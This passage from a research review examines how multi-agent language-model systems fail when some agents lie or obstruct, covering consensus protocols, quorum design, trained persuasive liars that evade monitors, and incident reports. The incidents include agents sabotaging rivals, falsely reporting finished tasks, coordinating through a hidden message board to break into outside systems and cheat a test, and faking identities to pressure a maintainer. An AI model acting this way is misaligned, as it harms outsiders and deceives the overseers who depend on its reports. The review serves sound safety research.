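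Detectors that learn from known attacks may also miss new ones. In Wu and colleagues' tests, G-Safeguard's detection rate fell to 81–83% when attackers copied other agents' messages and changed small details of meaning, while the backward-tracing method stayed at 94–95%. SAIGuard's results are encouraging here because its training included no attacks, though it could still misclassify a new kind of legitimate work as an attack. *OpenEvoShield* (2026) points out that normal behaviour and attacks both change over time, and proposes a detector that keeps updating its model of normal behaviour and labels unfamiliar attacks as unknown.

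### When the reviewer or scorer is the problem

A reviewer with the power to rewrite messages is an attractive target. An Inspector handles every message in the team, so a corrupt one would have at least as much influence as the hub of a star network. A corrupt Fixer would control the final code. McAllister and colleagues did not test an attack on the Fixer or an attacker that adapts to the reviewer's report.

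Wu and colleagues tested attacks on their scoring. When compromised agents reversed the labels on their own exchanges, so that contradiction counted as agreement, the team's accuracy fell by only about two points. But most labels were still honest, and an attacker who controlled the scoring model could reverse all of them. In a harder test, the attackers knew the network, the scoring method and the current scores, and they mixed right answers with wrong ones to avoid detection. Correct identification fell to 81–82%, but the team's accuracy fell by only two or three points. Attackers that often answer correctly do less harm, and the method sometimes removed agents that were passing on the attackers' errors.

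An honest reviewer can still miss the same errors as the rest of the team, especially if it runs on the same model. But Kohli's judges shared many errors even when they came from different developers. Software tests are less prone to this problem. In the case where the reviewer invented a successful test, running the code once on the same example would have revealed the bug.

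## Can agents reach agreement when some obstruct it?

A team can settle a dispute about a program by running the code, but many teams have to agree on one plan, price or setting without such a test. A bad agent can harm these teams just by keeping the others from deciding, even if it never gets a wrong answer accepted.

### Agreement, validity and liveness

Computer scientists usually require three things of a group that must make a joint decision. Agreement means that no two honest members decide differently. Validity means that the value they decide on is acceptable by a standard that depends on the task, which can be as weak as "an honest member proposed it" or as strong as "it is correct". Liveness means that the honest members eventually decide.

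A group can meet any two of three requirements, which are to agree, to finish, and to choose something acceptable, without meeting the third. Suppose five agents have each proposed a meeting time. If each enters its own proposal in the calendar, they all decide immediately on acceptable times, but they don't agree. If they have a fixed rule to meet at 3 a.m., they agree and finish, but on a time nobody can accept. If they wait until all five have confirmed the same proposal, they will never choose different times or a bad one, but one silent member can keep them waiting forever.

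### Negotiating a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models can meet all three conditions by talking. Each honest agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a short public explanation, read all the proposals, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A result was valid only if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another.

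Without any bad agents, groups of 4, 8 or 16 reached valid agreement in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Yet honest agents could easily solve the task in two rounds if they all announced their starting numbers and then adopted the lowest.

Qwen3-14B groups reached valid agreement in 59.1% of runs when the prompt warned that malicious agents might be present and in 75.4% when it didn't, and they took about half as long without the warning. The prompt without the warning, as printed in the appendix, states that there are no malicious agents and tells the agents to trust each other, although Berdoz and colleagues describe it as leaving out any mention of malicious agents. The results therefore compare a warning with a reassurance that an operator can seldom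 give truthfully. A prompt with neither might give a result anywhere in between.

The researchers then added one to four bad agents to groups of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one bad agent made the success rate collapse. Most failed groups ran out of time, and few stopped on an invalid result.

### Why the groups stalled

The rule for stopping explains some of these timeouts. It counts the votes of all agents, including the bad ones, which were told that voting to continue was usually best. If they never vote to stop, the honest agents have to supply all the votes needed to stop.

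| Bad agents | Group size | Votes needed to stop | Honest agents available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 8 |

With three or four bad agents, one hesitant honest agent can keep the game going until time runs out, even if all eight honest agents already hold the same number. But a single bad agent does not raise the number of votes needed, so the voting rule cannot explain the collapse in that case. The honest agents' instructions may have contributed. One line required all agents to propose the same value to win, although another counted only the honest agents' values. An agent that took the first line literally would keep waiting for the bad agent to propose the same value.

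The experiment's design also helps explain why wrong values were rare. Berdoz and colleagues instructed the bad agents to prevent agreement, not to promote a number of their own, and tested no other strategy. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a liar could steer such a group to a number it had chosen. The large gap between the two Qwen models also suggests that stronger models might do much better.

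Groups can fail to agree even when there is no vote to stop. Anand and Pappas ran their number game for a fixed number of rounds and checked only whether the honest agents held the same number at the end. They call this "valid consensus", though any shared number counts. Groups of 15 honest and six bad agents failed in all 30 unfiltered runs, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. Six out of 21 is less than a third, so an algorithm exists that would guarantee agreement, but the agents, which ran on a small model, didn't behave as such an algorithm would.

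### Leaving agreement to software

In both games, the language models decided how to respond to disagreement, but ordinary software could do this instead. In the game designed by Berdoz and colleagues, a program could collect the starting numbers and give every agent the median, or the lower of the two middle numbers if the agent count is even. Because the simulator delivers identical messages to everyone, all the honest agents would hold the same number after one exchange, whatever the bad agents had sent. If the bad agents are a minority, the median also lies between the lowest and highest honest numbers.

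Even if the agents agree on a number, it might be one that only a bad agent had proposed, which would fail the study's test of validity. No rule can fully prevent this. If nine agents propose nine different numbers, no one can tell from the numbers alone which one came from the bad agent.

Software cannot take the median of written answers, but it can count votes on them and check signatures. The models then supply only the answers and votes, while the program enforces the rules. This prevents stalling caused by agents that don't address each other's points. Someone still has to decide which answer the group votes on, and many systems give that job to a leader.

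### Leaders that delay or mislead

BlockAgents, a system from 2024, records a group's decisions on a blockchain, a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed. As Jo and Park describe it, workers write answers and evaluators judge them. Each evaluator puts its assessments and the resulting rewards in a block, and the first to publish a valid block becomes the leader. The other evaluators debate the leader's block, and it enters the log if a majority approves. If no majority approves it within a set number of rounds, the process restarts with a new leader.

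A bad leader can therefore waste several rounds of slow model calls. When Jo and Park simulated this kind of protocol, the time to reach a decision rose almost in proportion to the number of bad agents. Their leaderless system, DecentLLMs, took about 221 seconds regardless of that number. The simulation assumed the worst case, in which one bad leader follows another. If three of ten agents are bad and each leader is picked at random, an average of only 0.43 bad leaders come before the first honest one. In BlockAgents, however, whichever agent publishes first becomes the leader, and a bad evaluator might often publish first by skipping the judging.

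Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) propose a different arrangement, Trusted MultiLLMN, in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models*. The model that receives the user's question leads and sends its answer to the others. Each follower writes its own answer and approves the leader's unless it rates its own higher. If the approvals carry more than two thirds of the voting weight, a second vote confirms the result and the answer is recorded on a blockchain.

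This gives some protection against a poor answer. With nine equally weighted members, the leader needs seven votes, including its own. If all the followers compare answers honestly and accurately, the leader's answer can pass only when at most two of them have a better one. But followers that overrate their own work will reject good answers, and the group may then fail to decide.

However, the members' votes do not have equal weight. The leader sets each member's weight based on how it judges that member's past answers and trustworthiness. This lets an honest leader limit the influence of weak or suspect members, but a malicious leader could give its accomplices most of the weight. The paper proves that the system tolerates bad members up to a third of the group, but the proof assumes equal votes, so it does not cover weighted voting. In the researchers' ratings of ten models, the top two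 held 38% of the weight for answer quality. If quality alone set the voting weights, those two could block every decision.

If the followers catch the leader misbehaving, the system advises the user to ask models on other devices. The reported gains in "consensus security" are no evidence that the followers would notice. Luo and colleagues define consensus security as the rate at which votes succeed, so a group that approved every wrong answer would get a perfect score. The gains also come from simulations with assumed trust values.

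Lee and colleagues also think leaders can be manipulated, and their Self-Anchored Consensus has no leader. But a group with no leader, or with an honest one, can follow its protocol perfectly and still reach the wrong decision.

### A correct vote for a wrong decision

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes several models that have to approve changes to a company's computer systems. An operator asks them to let a read-only account make changes to a live service. The models are "honest" only in the sense that they follow the voting protocol. Each one proves its identity, replies on time and signs a single vote. Enough of them approve to form a quorum, the number of votes a decision needs, and the change goes through even though it breaches a security boundary.

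A language model can follow every rule of the protocol and still misjudge a proposal. Older systems largely avoid this problem. Their theory assumes that every member outside the faulty minority checks proposals correctly, usually by running the same fixed program.

Voting alone cannot fix this. Suppose the software receives only names, signatures, votes and labels that identify the proposal and its evidence. A safe change and a dangerous one that the models have misjudged could produce identical records. The software must treat identical records the same way, so any rule that would accept the safe change would also accept the dangerous one. Ruling out the dangerous change requires something more, such as a direct check of the change, independent evidence about it, or a limit on how many members will make the same mistake. Extra copies of one model do not provide such a limit, because they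 share its flaws.

### Choosing a quorum from measured errors

He and Yu propose to measure how often members fail together and to set the quorum accordingly. Let N be the number of members, f the largest number that may be Byzantine, and q the quorum. Tests on cases with known answers then supply two more limits. One, e, is the largest number of honest members likely to approve the same bad change. The other, u, is the largest number likely to withhold a usable approval from a good change, for example by rejecting it or replying too late. Each of the three properties then sets a condition:

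- Validity requires q > f + e, so that liars and mistaken members together cannot form a quorum.
- Agreement requires q > (N + f) / 2. Any two quorums then share at least one honest member, which will not sign two conflicting decisions.
- Liveness requires q ≤ N − f − u, so that the remaining members can approve a good change without the others.

The paper illustrates this with two committees of seven, each with at most one Byzantine member. The error limits are invented.

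| | Seven copies of one model (e = 5, u = 2) | Models from three families (e = 2, u = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | at least 7 votes | at least 4 votes |
| Agreement | at least 5 votes | at least 5 votes |
| Liveness | at most 4 votes | at most 5 votes |
| Quorums that meet all three | none | 5 |

The classical conditions, which leave out e and u, would allow a quorum of five or six in both committees. In the first committee, one liar and five mistaken copies could fill a quorum of either size. The method's main strength is that an operator can use it to find out when no quorum is safe for a given committee. It also doesn't treat a committee as safer just because its members are varied, which is a sensible precaution given how many errors Kohli's nine judges shared.

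The method's weak point is measuring e. In the example, each error limit may fail 5% of the time, so the method guarantees only a 90% chance that both hold. Stricter limits need far more test cases. Even if a committee approved none of 500 dangerous changes in a test, its true rate of approving them could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. An attacker can also look for unusual requests that the committee handles worse than those in the test. He and Yu acknowledge this, and recommend retesting about every 30 days and after any change to the models or their tools. They have not yet tried the method on real committees.

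The tests also require someone to know the right answers. If a program can easily supply them, it could check the real proposals too, and the committee would add little. The method is most useful where a reliable check, such as review by human experts, is too slow or expensive to run on every decision.

In *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) later counted independent sources of evidence instead of agreeing agents, because ten models reading the same failed test provide no more evidence than one. Their example is a database whose main server no longer answers. If it has crashed, a backup should take over. If it is still running but a network fault has cut it off, promoting the backup would leave two servers accepting conflicting changes. The new system counts sources such as a direct query and a separate management connection. Software allows a repair only if it would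 be safe in every situation the evidence has not ruled out.

In an early pilot with 40 cases, strict checks of this general kind blocked every unsafe action, but they also blocked all 19 repairs that should have gone ahead. He and Yu then let agents correct rejected proposals and made the system gather more evidence when a case is unclear. The revised system allowed no unsafe actions in tests that met its assumptions, using cases that the researchers had labelled themselves. Operators must still write down the possible faults and safe responses in advance. He and Yu concede that for small, well-structured problems, an ordinary program that follows such rules is faster, cheaper and more reliable than a language model.

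## Do experiments with agents told to misbehave predict real failures?

The He and Yu method for choosing a quorum works only if a committee errs about as often in use as it did in tests. Most results in this field depend on a similar assumption, because most of the bad agents researchers have studied were ordinary models told to misbehave.

To predict a real failure from such an experiment, one has to assume four things:

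- An agent told to mislead behaves like a real bad agent.
- The honest agents in the test respond as deployed ones would.
- The test questions resemble real work.
- Bad agents are a minority, and they go bad independently of each other.

Each assumption fails in some cases. Some of these failures make experiments look too reassuring, and others make them look too alarming.

### Prompted liars and trained ones

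A prompted adversary can be too weak. Saboteurs running on GPT-3.5 lost track of their role, and the adversary in Amayuelas and colleagues' MMLU debates sometimes gave the right answer. *Persuasion from Within* measures how much more harm a lying agent does after training.

Its debates had three honest agents running on Qwen3.5-9B and one liar running on the smaller Qwen3-4B. The questions came from MMLU-Pro. A program assigned the liar a wrong option at random and filled in that answer every round, so the liar only had to write the arguments. Training had four stages:

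1. A small model learned from 11,528 recorded debates to imitate the honest agents. Given everything an agent has read, it writes that agent's next message and answer.
2. The liar drafted several arguments for the same situation, and the imitation predicted how the honest agents would respond to each. The liar learned to prefer the drafts with the best predicted effect.
3. The liar played whole debates against the imitation. It earned +1 if the majority ended on its wrong option and −1 if the majority was right, plus smaller rewards for raising the others' belief in the wrong option.
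4. The liar debated the real agents and again learned from its best and worst drafts.

In the final tests, the liar could also write eight drafts of each message and send the one with the best predicted effect. The table shows how often the honest agents' final answers were right.

| Liar | Honest agents right |
|---|---|
| None | 68.9% |
| Prompted only | 61.0% |
| Prompted only, best of eight drafts | 55.2% |
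| After stage 2 | 57.1% |
| After stage 3 | 45.4% |
| After stage 4 | 31.9% |
| After stage 4, best of eight drafts | 25.4% |

The prompted liar lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points and the fully trained one by more than 43, although both were built from the same model. Amayuelas and colleagues' best-of-N method, which involves no training, lowered accuracy only to 57.8% in the same debates. Training also made the liar harder to catch. A monitoring model that read the transcripts identified the fully trained liar in 13% of debates and the best-of-N liar in 27%.

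The attacker needs few debates with the real agents. An imitation trained on 3,000 recorded debates worked about as well, and the fourth stage used 2,882 more. Someone running one agent in a busy system could plausibly collect that many.

The liar learned to write derivations that only seemed to reach its answer, and to claim that the group already agreed. In one example, the agents had to add 1, 2, 3 and 4. All three honest agents answered 10, but the liar then wrote that the total was 12 and called this the "final consensus". One honest agent switched to 12, saying it agreed with the liar's calculation.

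The example also shows how easy these agents were to fool. They had no tools and could write only one to three sentences per turn, and one of the three was told to be extremely suggestible. An agent that could run code would be unlikely to accept that sum. The comparison between the two liars is fair because both faced the same agents, but stronger agents would probably limit the damage from both.

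The trained liar remained effective on unfamiliar questions. It eliminated 60% to 70% of the honest agents' correct answers on four other question sets, which ranged from medical exams to common misconceptions.

The researchers used a simpler game to test whether the attack transfers to other models. In this game, three honest agents have ten rounds to agree on a whole number from 0 to 20. The researchers trained a separate liar for the game against an imitation of Qwen3.5-9B. The table shows how often the honest agents agreed.

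| Honest agents | No liar | Prompted liar | Trained liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.8% | 32.4% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.5% | 43.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.6% | 43.2% | 26.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 92.1% | 56.1% | 28.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 93.6% | 59.4% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8% | 49.8% | 52.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94.1% | 78.5% | 75.3% |

Training gave the liar a clear advantage against four of the six unfamiliar models but made almost no difference against Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-12B. An agent that a real attacker trained on one system might therefore do no better on another than an agent simply prompted to lie.

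Experiments can also give a bad agent too many advantages. The researchers told the liar in the debates that its assigned answer was wrong, and they trained it against agents whose instructions it knew. The liar kept 89% to 94% of its effect when the researchers reworded those instructions, so knowing them mattered little. Direct access to every honest agent mattered more. When the liar in the number game was at the edge of a star network with a stubborn agent at the hub, groups agreed in 88% of games, compared with 80% when an ordinary agent took the liar's place.

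### Influence without argument

Agents prompted or trained to lie try to win arguments, but other agents may be influenced more by what their teammates do than by what they argue. *Peer pressure works on AI agents* (Laurmaa, 2026) describes a test of this at the security company Check Point. An agent had to write a financial report that required a file from a folder it had been told not to open. To obey, it had to say that it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, it read a board with messages from ten teammates. The researchers had scripted all the messages.

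The agent opened the folder in 33% of runs when nobody tried to persuade it. When teammates argued for opening the folder, the rate fell to between 9% and 17%, depending on the argument. In another series, teammates promised to obey the rule, then reported that they had changed their minds and opened the file. They gave no reasons and did not ask the agent to follow them. The agent opened the folder in 44% of runs with no such reversals and in 98% with eight. In more than 400 violations, it never cited a teammate as a reason.

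Check Point sells security products, and its researchers tuned the scenario so that the agent would start undecided, which made it easier to sway. They also used only one model. Even so, anyone who tested only prompted persuaders would have concluded that bad colleagues made this agent more obedient.

### Real agents and real work

Many of the experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or small open models, usually in groups of three to nine, on questions with one right answer. Newer models can be much harder to fool on such questions. In Liu and colleagues' tests, liars caused far fewer errors in groups running on GPT-6 Astra than in those running on GPT-4o. Results from older models therefore probably overstate how often a lie about an easily checked fact would succeed today. The honest agents also usually had no warning about liars, but a company can include one in its agents' instructions.

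Exam questions leave out some risks of real work, where agents with tools can send emails and delete files, often without anyone voting on it first. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six such agents for two weeks. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, long-term memory and access to a chat server. The agents managed email accounts, and they could run commands and rewrite their own instructions. Twenty researchers interacted with them, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

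The paper's case studies include agents that obeyed people other than their owners, disclosed private information, and passed unsafe practices and defamatory claims to other agents. One agent trying to protect a secret had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. A multiple-choice test would not reveal these false reports, which can mislead every agent that builds on the work.

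The study shows that these failures can happen but not how often, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and needed only a single example to demonstrate one. Humans initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used the scheduling features that would have let them work unprompted. The results therefore show more about how agents respond to manipulative people than about how a team behaves when left alone. The agents did resist some attacks, for example by refusing to help forge an email.

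Real work can also go badly when every agent is honest. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game. As the groups grew, a smaller share of the agents' code changes made it into the shared project. This share fell steeply with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose changes often conflicted and were abandoned. In such a group, it would be hard to notice a saboteur or measure its damage.

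### When nobody assigns a villain

Experimenters usually corrupt a few agents and leave the rest honest. This is realistic if agents go bad independently. Suppose each of five agents has a 5% chance of going bad on a given task. If they go bad independently, three or more do so in about 0.12% of tasks. If a single cause makes all five go bad together, this happens in 5% of tasks, about 43 times as often.

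Copies of one model often do the same thing in the same situation. When 30 of Anthropic's agents started work at the same time, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. In another experiment, agents sharing a system with limited capacity all flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million job requests. Each agent was only trying to complete its own jobs, but their combined requests blocked nearly all of them.

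Anthropic also tested what happens when agents' goals conflict. It gave three copies of the same model four hours to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model it tested. With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They locked each other out of the machine, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

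How the conflict ended depended on the model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcing the others out or did not settle. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. In many truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in. But Mythos agents often locked out their rivals before making peace, so a truce did not mean the agents had behaved well throughout.

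Agents that reached a truce could also fail their users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the programming languages. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losing agents then abandoned what their users had asked for.

Each agent was trying to do its assigned job, so a test of any one of them alone might have found nothing wrong. Because Anthropic designed the scenario to make conflict unavoidable, these rates are not estimates for ordinary work. But the idea for the scenario came from behaviour Anthropic had seen in real use.

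### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents caused real harm without anyone telling them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which each agent was supposed to work alone. The agents found a way to coordinate by leaving each other messages in a package manager. Over several days, they broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to look for ways to cheat on the test.

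Many of the agents had the same reason to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. At its height, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90% of them joined the attack. A majority vote would therefore have approved the attack, and a filter that removes dissenters would have removed the agents that refused.

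The attackers were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but they were a majority on the board. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. A group that agents can choose to join may therefore have a higher share of bad agents than the whole population.

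The agents also influenced each other. One agent stopped because attacking an outside company was not part of its task. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Xie and colleagues had found the same weakness in small teams, where a false claim spread far more often when it looked like an instruction from someone in authority.

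The number of agents that joined because of their peers is harder to determine. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about how the test was scored and 21 as mentioning help for their peers or the group. This suggests that a shared motive mattered more than loyalty, but Laurmaa's agent never mentioned its teammates even though they had changed its behaviour. Wijk and colleagues also did not check the classifications in detail.

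Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Some refused, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. No agent alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so.

After some agents impersonated others, at least 19 agents began publishing cryptographic keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. The signatures could prove that two messages came from the same agent, but not that anyone should obey the messages. At least one agent appears to have trusted a signature without checking it.

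The usual measures of damage would have missed much of this failure, because accuracy drop and resilience indicate damage only when the group is doing something worthwhile. Here, better cooperation made the outcome worse. These agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, and some even risked failing their own tasks to help the others.

OpenAI had run the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and without the monitoring of agents' reasoning that it used elsewhere. When it later gave the model ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall by a factor of more than 100. The incident therefore doesn't indicate how often customers' agents would do the same.

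### Mythos 5 and the fake identities

Later that month, agents also acted against outsiders in a test at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 runs of two security challenges. These attempts were unsuccessful, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. According to further AISI figures quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*, the actions took place in 10 of the runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19.

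The incident matters for research on groups for two reasons. First, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. This resembles a Sybil attack aimed at a person. Second, Anderson adds that copies of Mythos 5 in separate runs coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. The runs were therefore not fully independent, so the 10 affected runs cannot safely be counted as 10 separate events.

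Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, notes in Scientific American that people have grouped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents found their own way out of containment, whereas AISI had enabled internet access on purpose. Martin sees a lack of monitoring as the failure common to both. Both incidents happened in tests where agents were asked to exploit software, so they are poor evidence of how a team that writes reports or answers customers would behave.

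### When a test gives a lower bound

Experiments with prompted adversaries are still useful despite these incidents. A researcher can place the same lie at the hub and at the edge of a network, repeat the test hundreds of times, and compare the results with those of an identical team that has no liar. Investigators of the OpenAI incident had to reconstruct events from more than 70,000 messages and files, and could not rerun that week without the message board. Experimenters also know which agent is lying, so they can measure how often a detector accuses the wrong one.

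A prompted adversary can also give a lower bound on how much harm is possible. Let D(a) be the damage that attacker a does to a particular team on a particular task. The strongest attacker does at least as much damage as any other, so

max D(a) ≥ D(prompted adversary).

In *Persuasion from Within*, an agent prompted to lie lowered accuracy by 8 points, and one trained to lie lowered it by 43. The strongest attacker could therefore lower accuracy by at least 43 points, much more than the experiment with the prompted agent showed.

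The bound holds only for the same honest agents, task and safeguards. A result with GPT-3.5 sets no lower limit on the damage to a team running on GPT-6 Astra, and one without tools sets none for agents that can check a claim by running code. The bound also requires that the prompted adversary have no more access than a real attacker could get. For example, the attacker that knew which questions would set its trust score may have done more damage than any real attacker could.

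Even when the bound holds, it applies to the strongest attacker, not the typical one. It also leaves out how often a bad agent appears. If a lying agent would lower accuracy by 30 points but is present in only one task in a thousand, the average loss is 0.03 points. Experiments measure the drop in accuracy, but an operator has to estimate the frequency of bad agents from records of real use.

By the same reasoning, a defence's performance against agents prompted to lie is an upper limit on the protection it guarantees. DecentLLMs, for example, usually withstood ordinary prompted liars but failed about half the time against liars with optimised messages. A defence that fails against prompted liars needs fixing, but success against them is only weak evidence that it is safe.

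A test with one liar may also give a bound that is far too low for a team whose members can all misbehave together. Researchers can study that danger without telling any agent to misbehave. They can give every agent the same impossible task, or incompatible goals, as Anthropic did, and count how many break the rules.
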